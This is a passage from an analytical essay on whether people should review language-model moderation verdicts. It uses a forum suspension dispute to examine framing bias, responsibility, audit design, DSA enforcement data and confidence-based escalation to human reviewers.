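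In Huq's view, machine decisions have reasons behind them because people supplied those reasons earlier, when they chose the system's goal and its training data. This fairly describes how a model comes to enforce a rule against insults. But if calling a complainant "Me" changes the verdict, presumably nobody at the forum or at the company that built the model decided that "Me" deserved the benefit of the doubt, so the change has no such reason behind it.

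### Someone to answer for the verdict

The argument from responsibility starts from the possibility of a mistake.

1. If a serious penalty is unjust, some person must be answerable for it.
2. People are answerable only for what they could control and foresee.
3. When a model decides alone, nobody controls or foresees the individual verdict.
4. So a person has to decide.

Susienka credits the term "responsibility gap" for this problem to Andreas Matthias, who wrote about learning machines in 2004. In Odile's case, the company that built the model did not intend it to favour narrators, the forum's owner wrote a prompt about insults, and Ruud only filed a complaint. Each contributed to the suspension without deciding that Odile should be suspended.

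The gap is easier to close than this suggests. The owner chose to let a model suspend people, and users can hold the owner answerable for that choice, much as they would blame an employer who put an untrained employee in charge. The argument therefore supports case review only if someone must answer for each verdict, not just for the system. This stricter standard has some merit, because if the owner tells Odile that the system is usually right, she still does not know why she lost her account.

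A human decision-maker can also be answerable in name only. Under the Nevada plan that AUSPUBLAW describes, a referee who agrees with the AI's recommendation signs it, while one who disagrees has to revise the document, and the state's employment department then investigates the discrepancy. Because agreeing takes so much less effort, a signature is weak evidence that anyone judged the case.

*The Technology of Outrage* (2024) argues that conscience motivates people to spend time on decisions with moral weight. People who run an AI system can avoid guilt by shifting the moral burden onto the program, and a moderator who clears a queue by clicking "confirm" could do the same. To close the responsibility gap, a platform would have to give moderators enough time and authority to disagree with the model, which costs far more than having them simply approve its decisions.

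### Asking for what the file leaves out

A complaint is one person's selection of facts, and the argument from contestability starts there.

1. A fair verdict on a dispute may depend on facts that the complaint leaves out.
2. The model judges the account that it receives.
3. A person can notice that something is missing and ask for it.
4. So a person has to decide.

A case that Huq takes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil supports this argument. Catherine Taylor of Arkansas could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. Nobody caught the mistake until one conscientious person looked into the result. Odile could be in a similar position. If Ruud had abused her in private messages, she would be the one to tell the forum, but the complaint form gives her no opportunity to do so.

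Premise 2 describes how platforms set up their models, and platforms could change that setup. The forum's software could send Odile a question and add her answer to the prompt. A chance to give her side might help Odile more than a human reviewer who reads only Ruud's account. Part of this argument is therefore a case for hearing both parties, whether a person or a model then decides. Adam-Prassl (2026) reaches a similar view about the law in *The Right to a Human Decision*. He concludes that the right to a human decision has failed on all counts, from accuracy to dignity, and that legal systems should find other ways to foster human agency.

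A human moderator can decide that an unexpected fact matters and depart from the set criteria and answers, which a fixed prompt does not allow. In *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), a study of how people view algorithmic decisions, one participant complained that an algorithm checks "studies" and "foreign languages" as yes or no and cannot evaluate what lies in between. A language model can read about what lies in between because it accepts free text. But if the prompt defines a personal attack and permits only the answers A and B, the model cannot report a mitigating fact that the definition omits.

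Huq replies that new facts are often irrelevant because the rule sets in advance which facts matter. A driver's excuses make no difference under a speed limit of 50 miles per hour, though they might under an instruction to drive reasonably. This reply works for a ban on spam links, but a rule against harassment is more like the instruction to drive reasonably, because whether a remark was harassment or a fed-up answer can depend on what came before it.

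### When review adds mistakes

Huq finds Taylor's case troubling but warns against designing a whole system around it. People whom the machine judged correctly will also ask for review, and reviewers cannot easily tell these "Elizabeth Taylors", as he calls them, from the "Catherines" it misjudged. Wealth, education or class may be better predictors of who appeals than innocence is. He also cites studies of sentencing and probation in which human discretion made outcomes less consistent or less accurate.

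Human review can increase the number of mistakes. Suppose a model suspends 1,000 users, 100 of them wrongly, and people review every case. The reviewers lift 80 of the wrongful suspensions, but they also lift 135 (15 percent) of the 900 deserved ones. Since 20 wrongful suspensions remain, the number of mistaken outcomes rises from 100 to 155.

The result depends on the model's accuracy. If the model had been wrong in 300 cases, the same reviewers would have lifted 240 wrongful suspensions and 105 deserved ones, and the mistakes would have fallen from 300 to 165. Huq has in mind well-designed tools that make fewer errors than people, but we lack evidence that models are that good at attributing blame. The four models in the Wikipedia experiment blamed the annotated attacker in only about two-thirds of cases, even with all usernames left in place. That is an imperfect measure of accuracy, but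 it gives a platform little reason to trust the model over a reviewer.

The example also counts both kinds of mistake equally. Huq observes that criminal courts tolerate some wrongful convictions, because they require proof beyond reasonable doubt, not certainty. That standard is still demanding because, as Justice Harlan wrote in an opinion Huq quotes, convicting an innocent person is far worse than letting a guilty one go free. If a wrongful suspension counts twice as much as a wrongly lifted one, the reviewers in the first example do more good than harm, because the weighted total of mistakes falls from 200 to 175. But a platform cannot assume this weighting, because lifting a deserved suspension may return an abuser to the person who complained.

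If a person decides every serious penalty before it takes effect, users don't have to appeal to get human review, so it matters much less who appeals. Levesque (2024) calls the exemption of elites from automated treatment "analog privilege" and gives content moderation as an example, where most users are subject to bulk guesswork and a select few get human review. Requiring human decisions on serious penalties for everyone would remove this privilege, but the platform would have to pay for many more reviewers.

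Huq's remaining worry is that reviewing individual cases uses up resources that would do more good in testing and repairing the system. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions as well as system-wide controls. Case reviews and system repairs do compete for money, but reviews can also show where a system goes wrong, a use Huq himself allows for.

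### A feature that no rule mentions

The argument from arbitrariness relies directly on the framing experiments.

1. A platform that publishes rules and penalises people under them owes each user a verdict based on those rules.
2. If narrative framing changes the verdict, a feature that no rule mentions has decided the case.
3. So the platform wrongs the user who loses because of the framing.
4. A person who examines the case can set the framing aside.
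5. So a person has to decide.

Premise 4 is a claim about how well reviewers perform, so it needs its own evidence. Premise 1 also needs a defence, because arbitrary treatment is not always wrong. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) consider what people might mean when they call an algorithm's decision arbitrary, using employers and lenders as examples. One meaning is that the decision was unpredictable, which matters only if applicants had a right to predict the outcome. Another is that no rule constrained it, but algorithms follow rules even when nobody can understand them.

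They conclude that "arbitrary" most plausibly means that the tool serves the decision-maker's own aims less well than it might. An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is arbitrary in this sense. But she has no duty to applicants to pursue her own interests efficiently, so the arbitrary choice alone does not wrong them.

Creel and Hellman allow exceptions. A selector who has promised to use certain criteria, or invited people to rely on them, may wrong applicants by using different ones. Some settings, such as criminal justice, also carry a duty to be accurate. Moderation fits these exceptions better than hiring does, because a platform publishes its rules, asks users to accept them and punishes people for breaking them. On this account, the platform wronged Odile by breaking its promise, and the arbitrariness matters because it is how the platform broke that promise.

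Published rules also settle a difficulty with the principle that like cases deserve like treatment. Creel and Hellman point out that cases are alike only relative to some purpose. A rule against personal attacks supplies that purpose, and under it Odile's insult is the same whether the transcript calls her "Me" or Ruud.

Huq's discussion of statistical evidence gives a further reason to reject framing as a basis for blame. Suppose a laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. The owner, who is out, guesses that it is blue, and a friend walks past and sees that it is. Both are right, but only the friend would have believed something else if the screen had been another colour. Huq accepts that this sensitivity to the facts matters for deterrence and perhaps for blame.

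If a model favours narrators because narrators in its training stories were seldom at fault, it is in the owner's position. It may often be right, but attackers can improve their chances by reporting first, which weakens the penalty as a deterrent. Huq gives this problem little weight because governments mostly use machine learning for predictions, but a moderation verdict is about what someone has already done.

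### The same error everywhere

Creel and Hellman worry about arbitrariness when many decision-makers share it. Hiring managers have different quirks, so a candidate who fails with one may succeed with another. If they all use the same algorithm, it can reject the same qualified people every time. Excluding people from many important opportunities requires a justification, and a tool's reliance on irrelevant features is not one.

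Systems easily pick up such features. Creel and Hellman describe one that seemed to diagnose pneumonia from lung scans but had learned to recognise the word PORTABLE, which the scanner in the ambulance stamped on its images. Buying systems from different companies may not solve the problem, because models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes.

It is unclear to what extent moderation already has this problem. The models in the Wikipedia experiment differed widely in how strongly they favoured "Me". But if one model judges every dispute on a large platform, a user whose style it misreads will keep losing there and on any other platform that adopts the same model.

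Creel and Hellman propose randomness, not human review, as the remedy. Suppose ten of 1,000 applicants are well qualified. One model finds all of them except Juan, and another finds all except Alice. An employer who always uses the model that misses Juan will never interview him. If the employer picks between the two models at random for each decision, both candidates have a chance, and the selection is no less accurate overall.

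A lottery would work less well in moderation. Llama, Qwen and Mistral all leaned towards "Me", so a random choice among them would still favour the narrator. A lottery is also harder to defend for suspensions than for job interviews. If two models disagree about whether Odile broke a rule, the platform has still promised her a verdict based on its rules, and drawing lots does not provide one.

### Who loses when the wording decides

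Framing poses the greatest risk to the person who did not tell the story. The models in the Wikipedia experiment blamed attackers less often when the attacker was "Me", so victims who do not report first lose some of their protection, often without knowing how the other party worded the complaint. If users learn that whoever reports first does better, they will hurry to report quarrels they might otherwise have settled.

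People who write less persuasively may also lose. Someone who is upset or writing in a second language may not find the tone that works with a model. That tone is hard to guess. For example, in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's tests, narrators fared slightly worse when they added that they had done nothing wrong. The tests altered texts and did not compare writers, so the size of this disadvantage is unknown. If it falls mainly on a vulnerable group, Creel and Hellman's account gives that group another reason to complain, because harming them more than others cannot be justified when the tool is arbitrary.

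Other users will learn which wording works. Someone who harasses people can file several reports, see which ones succeed and reuse the phrases against others. Li and colleagues found that models withheld criticism more often after being told that the user was lonely, and anyone can claim to be lonely. A trick that fools the model may work across the whole platform, whereas different human moderators may not all fall for it. The experiments did not involve this kind of deliberate manipulation, but a determined user would look for the effects they measured.

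### If the model were perfectly consistent

Suppose a developer produced a model with complete frame invariance. The arguments would fare differently.

| Argument | Against a model with complete frame invariance | What might satisfy it without case review |
|---|---|---|
| Respect | Still holds | Nothing, if only a person can give reasons |
| Responsibility | Still holds | A named person who answers for the whole system |
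| Contestability | Still holds, since a steady verdict can rest on an incomplete file | A hearing for both parties before the verdict |
| Arbitrariness: a feature outside the rules | Fails as far as framing is concerned | The consistent model itself |
| Arbitrariness: repeated error | Still holds if the model has other faults, which consistency makes harder to escape | A variety of models |

The argument from respect is the only one here that rules out every substitute for a human decision, but its premises are also the most disputed. The framing experiments add most to the argument about published rules, and they make it more urgent to hear from the absent party. Anyone who supports case review only because of those experiments would have to abandon that position once a model arrived whose verdicts were less affected by framing.

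Huq would go further and replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one from a system that people have tested and corrected. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) criticise the reasoning that human judgment is so flawed that machines must be an improvement. They argue that this reasoning leaves out the special emotional and moral considerations involved in decisions about people.

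On this point Huq is closer to his opponents than his conclusion suggests. He considers machines unsuited to decisions with an ethical or normative element, and suggests they may be unsuited to allocating blame. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) notes that he concedes machines may do worse than people at fundamental value choices. Susienka lists him among the advocates of a right to a human decision, though Huq's article rejects a general right.

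Huq wrote in 2020 about systems that learn to predict a measurable outcome. His exception depends on what machines can do, so better models could make it unnecessary. The models in the framing experiments are not good enough at attributing blame to do that. By Huq's standard, then, the forum could let a model detect Odile's insult, but a person should decide whether she or Ruud behaved worse and whether she deserves a thirty-day suspension.

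## The case for automated decisions supervised by audit

If the gardening forum adopted Huq's idea of a machine decision from a well-tested system, its model could suspend Odile without anyone reading her file. The forum would rely on system oversight alone, in which people test and repair the model, the prompt and the rule. The main attraction is that one repair improves every later verdict, whereas a moderator who corrects Odile's verdict leaves the system unchanged.

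### Moderation as administration

In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, the legal scholar Douek (2022) proposes treating moderation as "mass speech administration" and holding platforms accountable for the decisions they make before any particular case arises. She says the usual picture of moderation as a kind of court is misleading. In that picture, a policy team writes the rules, moderators and software apply them to one post after another, and users who lose can appeal. Lawmakers who rely on it give users ever more rights of appeal, which in her view produces "accountability theatre".

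One of Douek's reasons, given in *Governing Online Speech* (2021), is that mistakes are certain at this scale, so a platform has to decide which kinds of error it prefers. In an interview on Hendrix's *The Sunday Show* (2022), she gives the example of Facebook, which tried to enforce a ban on mask advertisements at the start of the pandemic and also took down volunteer mask makers. Looser enforcement would have spared the volunteers but let through more sellers of counterfeit masks. A moderator cannot settle which mistake is worse by reviewing one volunteer's post.

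Appeals also give a distorted view of a platform's mistakes. Douek cites a quarterly report showing that the Oversight Board received twenty times as many appeals from people whose own content had been removed as from people who wanted someone else's content removed. She sees no reason to think that Facebook was twenty times less accurate at taking posts down than at leaving them up. A platform that learned only from appeals would hear often from users like Odile but would rarely find out that it had wrongly dismissed a complaint like Ruud's.

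Some violations can't be seen in a single post. When a crowd harasses someone, each message may look harmless, so a moderator who checks them one at a time may find nothing to remove. Framing bias can't be seen in a single file either. Somebody chose the label "Me" when writing the forum's software, long before Odile's quarrel.

Douek wrote before platforms began handing such decisions to prompted language models, and she addresses what regulators should demand. She argues that case-by-case review cannot by itself make a platform accountable. A platform could accept this and still review serious penalties, so the case for doing without human decisions must also rest on the cost and delay of human review and the harm to reviewers.

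### Volume, delay and harm to reviewers

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to file a statement of reasons for each moderation decision that affects a user. In early September 2026, the European Commission's public database listed 3.8 billion statements from the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Platforms had marked 43 percent of the decisions as fully automated. But Maynard finds in *DSA statements of reasons* that Google Shopping files the large majority of the statements, almost all of them about product listings rather than speech.

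According to Social Media Today's *TikTok publishes latest EU usage, enforcement data* (2026), TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content in the second half of 2025, and automated systems dealt with 93.8 percent of violating content without human review. Blogspan's *KI-Moderation bei Meta*, which summarises a Financial Times report, says that in 2025 Meta gave language models about half of the requests that had previously gone to human moderators. Meta plans to exceed 90 percent in some categories by the end of 2026.

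Applying the automated share to TikTok's removals gives about 105 million automated decisions in six months. If a person spent one minute on each, the work would take 1.75 million hours, or about 1,950 reviewers working 900 hours each. That would be expensive, but probably not impossible for a service with 178 million monthly users in the EU. Serious penalties are presumably much rarer than removals, so having people decide only those cases would cost less, even if each took longer. The volume of decisions is a strong reason not to review them all, but a weaker reason not to review suspensions.

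An audit needs far fewer people. Reviewing a random sample of 10,000 removals would take about 170 hours at a minute each. If 2.4 percent of removals were wrong, the sample would estimate that rate to within about 0.3 percentage points. Reviewing the other 105 million would correct individual mistakes but add little to what the platform knows about its error rate.

Delay is a separate problem. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 serious complaints a day and its reviewers can decide 900. After thirty days, 3,000 cases are waiting, and a new complaint takes more than three days to reach a reviewer. A harasser can keep posting during that time. The model could freeze the account until a person decides, but freezes would also punish people who turn out to be innocent.

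Reviewing content can also harm the people who do it. EFF reports that moderators suffer "devastating mental health consequences" from looking at horrific content, often for little pay. Douek suggests that a platform might accept some automated errors to spare moderators from material such as child sexual abuse images. This argument is much weaker for a quarrel about pruning. Automation also shifts some of the harm to the people hired to train the models, who EFF notes face similar conditions. Many of them look set to lose their jobs to those models, according to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026).

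### Reducing a bias after measuring it

One argument for automated decisions is that a model's bias is easier to test for and correct than a person's. A moderator who has judged Odile's quarrel will recognise it if it comes back with the labels swapped, so testing moderators for framing bias requires separate groups for the two versions. A model can judge both versions any number of times without remembering the earlier runs. If the tests reveal a bias, engineers can change the prompt or the model, and the change applies to every later case. The argument's weakness is that it assumes engineers know how to remove the bias without causing another problem.

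If labeling one party "Me" shifts the verdict, the forum can call the parties "User 1" and "User 2" instead. This takes almost no effort, but it does not help with the complaint itself, in which Ruud describes the quarrel in his own words.

In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested broader remedies. They built 24,070 scenarios with two options each, drawn from moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles. They had a language model retell each scenario in three ways. One retelling emphasised a particular value, another stressed short-term or long-term consequences, and the third described an option more vividly. The changes deliberately favoured the option the model had first rejected, so the results measure pressure in one direction rather than everyday variation in wording.

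The value-coloured versions flipped 36 to 47 percent of decisions, depending on the model, compared with 18 to 22 percent for ordinary paraphrases. Vivid descriptions flipped no more decisions than paraphrases did, on average. Some of the flips may be reasonable, because the retellings can change what they describe. In one example, a post with "harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate", which a moderator might fairly treat differently.

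The table shows the flip rate across all three kinds of retelling with no remedy, with an instruction to evaluate objectively, and with VALIGN, the researchers' method. The Wikipedia experiment also included all three models.

| Model | No remedy | Instruction to be objective | VALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.6% | 50.7% | 13.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 21.9% | 52.3% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.3% | 53.1% | 21.1% |

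Asking for objectivity made every model less consistent. Asking for reasoning first, or moving the story into the third person, also reduced consistency. However, random choice between two options would produce a flip rate near 50 percent, so the instruction may have disrupted these small models' answers in general without making them more responsive to framing. Kim and Flanigan's instruction to ignore outside consensus made models steadier, but a forum cannot assume that a sensible-sounding instruction will help.

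VALIGN begins with an instruction to step back from urgency and emotional pull and to judge by core values. It also alters the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the text partway through the computation. The researchers ask the model which values guide its decisions and record the direction of the hidden state as it processes the question. They also find the four directions in which changes of vividness and time horizon move the hidden state most. When the model judges a case, VALIGN pushes the hidden state towards the value direction and removes the part that lies along the other four:

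h* = h + αw

h′ = h* − Σ (h*·vᵢ)vᵢ

Here h is the original hidden state, w the value direction, α the strength of the push, and v₁ to v₄ the four framing directions.

The method more than halved Llama's flip rate but helped Mistral only slightly. Mistral and Qwen still changed almost a third of their decisions when given value-coloured retellings. The method also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which customers of a closed commercial model do not have. It bases decisions on the model's own values, whereas forum operators need them based on the forum's rules. None of the retellings changed the narrator, so the effect on narrator bias is unknown.

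A partial repair can make framing bias worse. When Hwang and colleagues left out the step that removes the four framing directions, Llama's flip rate on the time-horizon retellings was 45.6 percent, compared with 30.2 percent for the untreated model. The training that Farzi and colleagues propose might work better, but it is untested. Framing bias is currently much easier to measure than to remove, so anyone who attempts a repair has to measure again afterwards.

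### A framing audit, step by step

The work described here includes no standard framing audit, but the experiments provide most of what is needed to build one. On the gardening forum, the audit could work as follows.

1. The auditor collects a fixed set of two-person disputes in every language the forum uses and for every rule under which the model assigns blame. The set stays the same between audits so that the results are comparable, and the auditor keeps it from the model's developers so that they cannot train on it.
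2. The auditor runs a perspective swap test on each dispute, using the forum's complete system with its real prompt and rule. A second round adds an identical self-description, such as "I was only trying to help", to whichever party narrates.
3. The auditor repeats each version several times to measure the noise floor.
4. For every language and rule, the auditor reports the flip rate and the gap between verdicts against the other party and verdicts against the narrator.
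5. The auditor compares each gap with a tolerance that the forum published before the test.
6. The forum repeats the audit whenever it changes the prompt or the model, or its supplier updates the model.

Because each party narrates once, a model that must blame one of them, and reaches the same verdict whoever narrates, will blame the narrator in exactly half of its verdicts. The auditor can therefore test the model without knowing who was at fault. This is very useful in languages with poor training data. EFF cites research by the Center for Democracy and Technology that found inconsistent and inaccurate labels in datasets for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, partly because companies hired too few annotators who speak those languages.

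The invented results below show why the auditor should report the gap separately for each group.

| Language and rule | Share of disputes | Against the narrator | Against the other party | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, personal attacks | 60% | 49.0% | 51.0% | 2 |
| English, harassment | 35% | 48.5% | 51.5% | 3 |
| Arabic, personal attacks | 3% | 45.5% | 54.5% | 9 |
| Arabic, harassment | 2% | 43.0% | 57.0% | 14 |
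| All disputes | 100% | 48.6% | 51.4% | 2.8 |

With a tolerance of three points, the system passes overall but fails badly in Arabic. The forum must also set the tolerance before seeing the results, because otherwise it could decide afterward that nine points is acceptable. Even a three-point gap means that about thirty more people per 1,000 disputes get the blame when the other party tells the story than when they tell it themselves.

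Small samples could hide a failure. If 15 percent of verdicts flip, a test with 1,000 disputes measures the gap to within about 2.4 points, so the true gap could be above four points when the measured gap is two. An auditor who measured a gap of two points would need about 5,700 disputes to show with reasonable confidence that the true gap is below a tolerance of three. With 100 disputes in Arabic, the margin of error would be more than seven points.

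A gardening forum will never have that many disputes, but it could share the work with other platforms. Most platforms use pre-built language models, so a handful of models shapes moderation at scale, as ECNL's *Algorithmic gatekeepers* points out. An outside body could test those models once for many customers. Each forum would still have to check its own prompt, since van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that just rearranging the instructions changed many verdicts.

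The auditor also needs to be independent of people who benefit when the system passes. Douek describes reports that Facebook's lobbyists and growth teams interfered with enforcement decisions, and proposes separating such teams from those who apply the rules. The same separation could protect whoever chooses the disputes for the audit and sets the tolerance.

### What the misjudged user gets

TikTok says that 97.6 percent of its automated decisions were "confirmed as correct". If the remaining 2.4 percent were all mistakes, that would be about 2.5 million wrongful removals in six months. A system can pass a demanding audit and still leave that many people with a justified grievance, which a high average accuracy does not remedy.

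Defenders of audits have a partial answer. When an audit finds a fault, the platform can rejudge every past case the fault may have affected, including those of people who never appealed. If the forum discovers that "Me" biased its verdicts, it can rerun a year of disputes under neutral names and lift the suspensions that no longer stand. Few individual appeals could achieve as much. But this works only for faults that follow a pattern. If the model just misread Odile's joke, an audit is unlikely to catch the error.

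Individual remedies also correct many mistakes, so calling them "theatre" seems too harsh. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years. Outside bodies that settle disputes between users and platforms overturned 52 percent of the decisions in the cases they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. This shows that people who contest a decision often have good grounds, but 52 percent is not the error rate for all moderation, because people choose which decisions to contest.

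*Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, a reply to Douek in the *Harvard Law Review Forum*, objects that she presents a false choice. It argues that scholars had long described moderation as a system, and that individual decisions are essential parts of that system. Treating the two approaches as rivals could also undo procedural protections that users have only recently won. EFF recommends both.

Both kinds of oversight depend on records. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) says that in the vast majority of account suspension cases, platforms are unable or unwilling to provide the content the centre needs for an independent review. Without that content, an auditor could test the model on invented disputes but could not check its decisions about real users. A platform that had not kept the content could not rerun old cases either.

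### Steady verdicts that still depend on the model

Two models can each treat both narrators alike and still apply the forum's rule differently. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, gave more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups of people to seven systems, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Perspective API. The systems gave identical sentences markedly different hate speech scores, with especially large differences for some demographic groups. If the forum changed suppliers, someone might lose an account for a remark that the previous system would have allowed under the same rule.

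The framing audit would not detect this, because it compares a model only with itself. The forum would have to add cases whose answers its moderators have agreed on, and run them before each change of model. The audit would then lose the advantage of not needing to know who was right, and the moderators' disagreements and biases would affect its results.

The persona a prompt assigns to a model can also affect its verdicts. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had six models adopt politically extreme personas and judge the same content. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but personas with different politics differed in how readily they labelled content as harmful. On a politically targeted task, they tended to defend their own perspective. Accuracy alone can hide such differences. If one persona wrongly removed 100 left-wing posts out of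 1,000 and another wrongly removed 100 right-wing ones, both would score 90 percent. Platforms are unlikely to assign such extreme personas deliberately, so the size of the effect in ordinary moderation is unclear. An audit can check for it by testing the exact prompt in use and breaking down the errors by political side.

### When nobody acts on the results

The correctability argument depends on platforms repairing the errors they measure. According to documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked from Meta, the company's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77 percent of the time. Meta had this figure, but EFF says that five years later researchers in the region still report overzealous moderation.

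External audits can have the same weakness. The DSA already requires large platforms to undergo them, but *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) notes that the resulting documents do not address whether companies are keeping users safe. Pornhub's auditor rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, and the company again refused to introduce site-wide age verification. Exceeding a published tolerance would therefore need to trigger an automatic consequence. If the forum's model failed in Arabic, for example, it could lose the power to suspend Arabic-speaking users until it passed a retest.

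## The case for sending only unreliable verdicts to people

A platform can also send individual cases to people, instead of every case in a language. This is selective automation, and it depends on a test of which verdicts are reliable. If the test works, a person decides Odile's case when the model's verdict is unreliable, and the forum doesn't pay anyone to confirm that a casino link is spam. The danger is that a wrong verdict may pass the test, and then no person will see it unless somebody appeals.

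### Easy and hard cases

Huang (2024) argues in *Content Moderation by LLM* that researchers pay too much attention to accuracy, because moderation involves both easy and hard cases. Easy cases have a clear answer, and users want quick, correct decisions. Hard cases have no answer that everyone would accept, so users are more likely to respect the outcome if the platform explains it well and lets them take part. Huang counts dissents in 26 of the 43 free-speech cases that the US Supreme Court decided over twenty years. The court mostly hears difficult cases, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary moderation, but it shows that training and time don't remove disagreement among judges.

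A case can be hard for any of four reasons in Huang's account:

- Facts or context are missing. "William is such a Cheesehead" is a friendly remark about a Green Bay Packers fan to an American, but a Dutch reader may recognise a wartime slur.
- The rule is vague. Meta banned "praise" and "support" for dangerous people without giving examples of either.
- Two rules conflict. Facebook removed the photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam because it banned child nudity, then restored it for its historical importance.
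- The wording of a rule defeats its purpose. Facebook's rules required it to remove a comment that called someone a "cowardly bot", and the Oversight Board overturned the removal.

It is easy to tell whether Odile insulted Ruud but hard to tell whether she behaved worse than he did, for at least two of these reasons: the file may lack his private messages, and the rule on personal attacks doesn't mention provocation.

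In Huang's proposed workflow, older classifiers handle categories they already detect well, such as child sexual abuse images and copyright violations. A language model screens more contestable categories, such as hate speech. Human moderators review the cases the model is uncertain about and every case a user appeals, and experts take the most important ones. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a review of the field, adopts the same division and has the model point reviewers to the relevant parts of the policy in hard cases.

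The usual reason for human review, that a person is more likely to be right, is weaker for Huang's hard cases, where there may be no agreed answer. A reliability test could therefore look for verdicts that are probably wrong, cases on which people would disagree, or verdicts that depend on who tells the story. A test that is good at finding one of these may often miss the others.

### Coverage and accepted errors

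*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes the basic arrangement for models that compare two texts. The model gives a verdict f(x) on case x, and a separate measure gives a confidence c(x) between 0 and 1. The verdict stands if c(x) is at least λ, a threshold the platform sets. Otherwise, the model abstains.

Such a system can be judged by its coverage, which is the share of cases the model decides, and its error rate among accepted verdicts, which is the share of those decisions that are wrong. Suppose the forum's model would get 150 of 1,000 disputes wrong if it decided them all. If a threshold lets it decide 700 and it gets 35 of those wrong, coverage is 70 percent and the error rate among accepted verdicts is 5 percent. People receive the other 300 cases, including 115 that the model would have got wrong.

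A useless confidence measure would also give 70 percent coverage at some threshold. But it would pick the 700 cases more or less at random, so about 105 of them would be wrong and the error rate would stay at 15 percent. Coverage therefore measures how much review work a platform saves, but not whether the cases it leaves unreviewed are the ones with reliable verdicts.

### When a review is worth its cost

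If the forum wants to minimise the combined cost of mistakes and reviews, it can calculate when to involve a person. Let p be the chance that the model's verdict on a case is wrong, and q the chance that a reviewer would get the same case wrong. L is the harm that a wrong verdict does, and h is the cost of a review in the same units. Leaving the verdict alone costs pL on average. Sending the case to a person costs h, plus qL for the reviewer's own mistakes. A review is worth it when

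pL > h + qL

and dividing by L gives

p − q > h/L

The forum should therefore send a case to a person when the model's chance of error exceeds the reviewer's by more than h/L. With h = 2 and L = 50, that margin is 0.04. The invented figures below assume a reviewer who is wrong in 10 percent of cases.

| Possible penalty | Harm of a wrong verdict (L) | Margin (h/L) | Send the case if the model's chance of error exceeds |
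|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a message | 10 | 0.20 | 30% |
| Thirty-day suspension | 50 | 0.04 | 14% |
| Permanent ban | 1,000 | 0.002 | 10.2% |

For a permanent ban, the margin is close to zero. No confidence measure is precise enough to distinguish a 10.2 percent chance of error from a 10 percent one, so in practice the forum would have to send every ban to a person unless it had good evidence that the model was at least as accurate as the reviewers.

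L also depends on the kind of mistake the model might have made. If the model finds no breach after someone reports threats, L is the harm a wrong verdict would do to the person who reported them. The rule can therefore send a dismissed complaint to a human reviewer, which a requirement that people decide every serious penalty would not do.

People who claim a right to human review will object that the margin is never negative, so the rule leaves a case with the model whenever the model is at least as accurate as a reviewer, even if the penalty is a permanent ban. The forum could partly answer them by giving a human hearing a value of its own, r, which lowers the margin to (h − r)/L. If r is greater than h, the forum will send people some cases on which the model is slightly more accurate. But r is still weighed against other considerations, and a forum short of money could lower it. On Susienka's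 argument from respect, savings elsewhere cannot make up for denying someone a human decision. Huang's workflow partly answers this objection by sending appeals to people regardless of the model's confidence, but only after the user has been penalized.

### Asking the model again

The rule needs a value of p for each case. The easiest way to get one is to ask the model how sure it is, but its answers are a poor guide. In one of Jung and colleagues' tests, GPT-4's stated confidence correctly ranked a verdict that matched human opinion above one that didn't only 55 percent of the time, when guessing would score 50. Cautious wording is no better. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) tested language models on ambiguous social situations, and 33 of 36 replies to first-person accounts acknowledged uncertainty but did not carry it through to the conclusion.

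A more informative method is to put the same prompt to the model several times and see how much the verdicts vary. Entropy expresses the variation as one number. For K possible verdicts, with pₖ as the share of runs that gave verdict k, the normalised entropy is

H = −(1/log K) Σ pₖ log pₖ

H is 0 when every run gives the same verdict and 1 when the runs split evenly among all possible verdicts. With two possible verdicts, H is 0.47 if the model blames Odile in nine runs out of ten.

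Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested whether entropy could predict which verdicts would flip. They ran each of 200 posts 15 times per model and compared the entropy with how often edits to the post changed the verdict. The two were loosely correlated, from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3, although the paper's abstract gives a range of 0.37 to 0.71. Even where entropy was about 0.05, meaning the model nearly always gave the same verdict, the estimated chance of a flip was 15 to 25 percent.

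GPT-4.1 shows the problem most clearly. It gave the same verdict in all three runs on 96.1 percent of posts, so repeated runs would flag only 3.9 percent as unreliable. Yet changes in point of view flipped 17.2 percent of its verdicts. Even if every flagged post were among those that flipped, repeated runs would miss more than three quarters of the flips.

Repeated sampling finds cases where the model's verdict varies between runs. It can miss a systematic bias caused by framing, because only the model's random choice of words changes between runs, while the account stays the same. Suppose the model blames Odile in 98 of 100 runs when Ruud is "Me" in the account, and in 3 of 100 when Odile is. The model looks almost certain on either version, so the forum would accept the verdict on whichever version it happened to submit.

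### Learning from past mistakes

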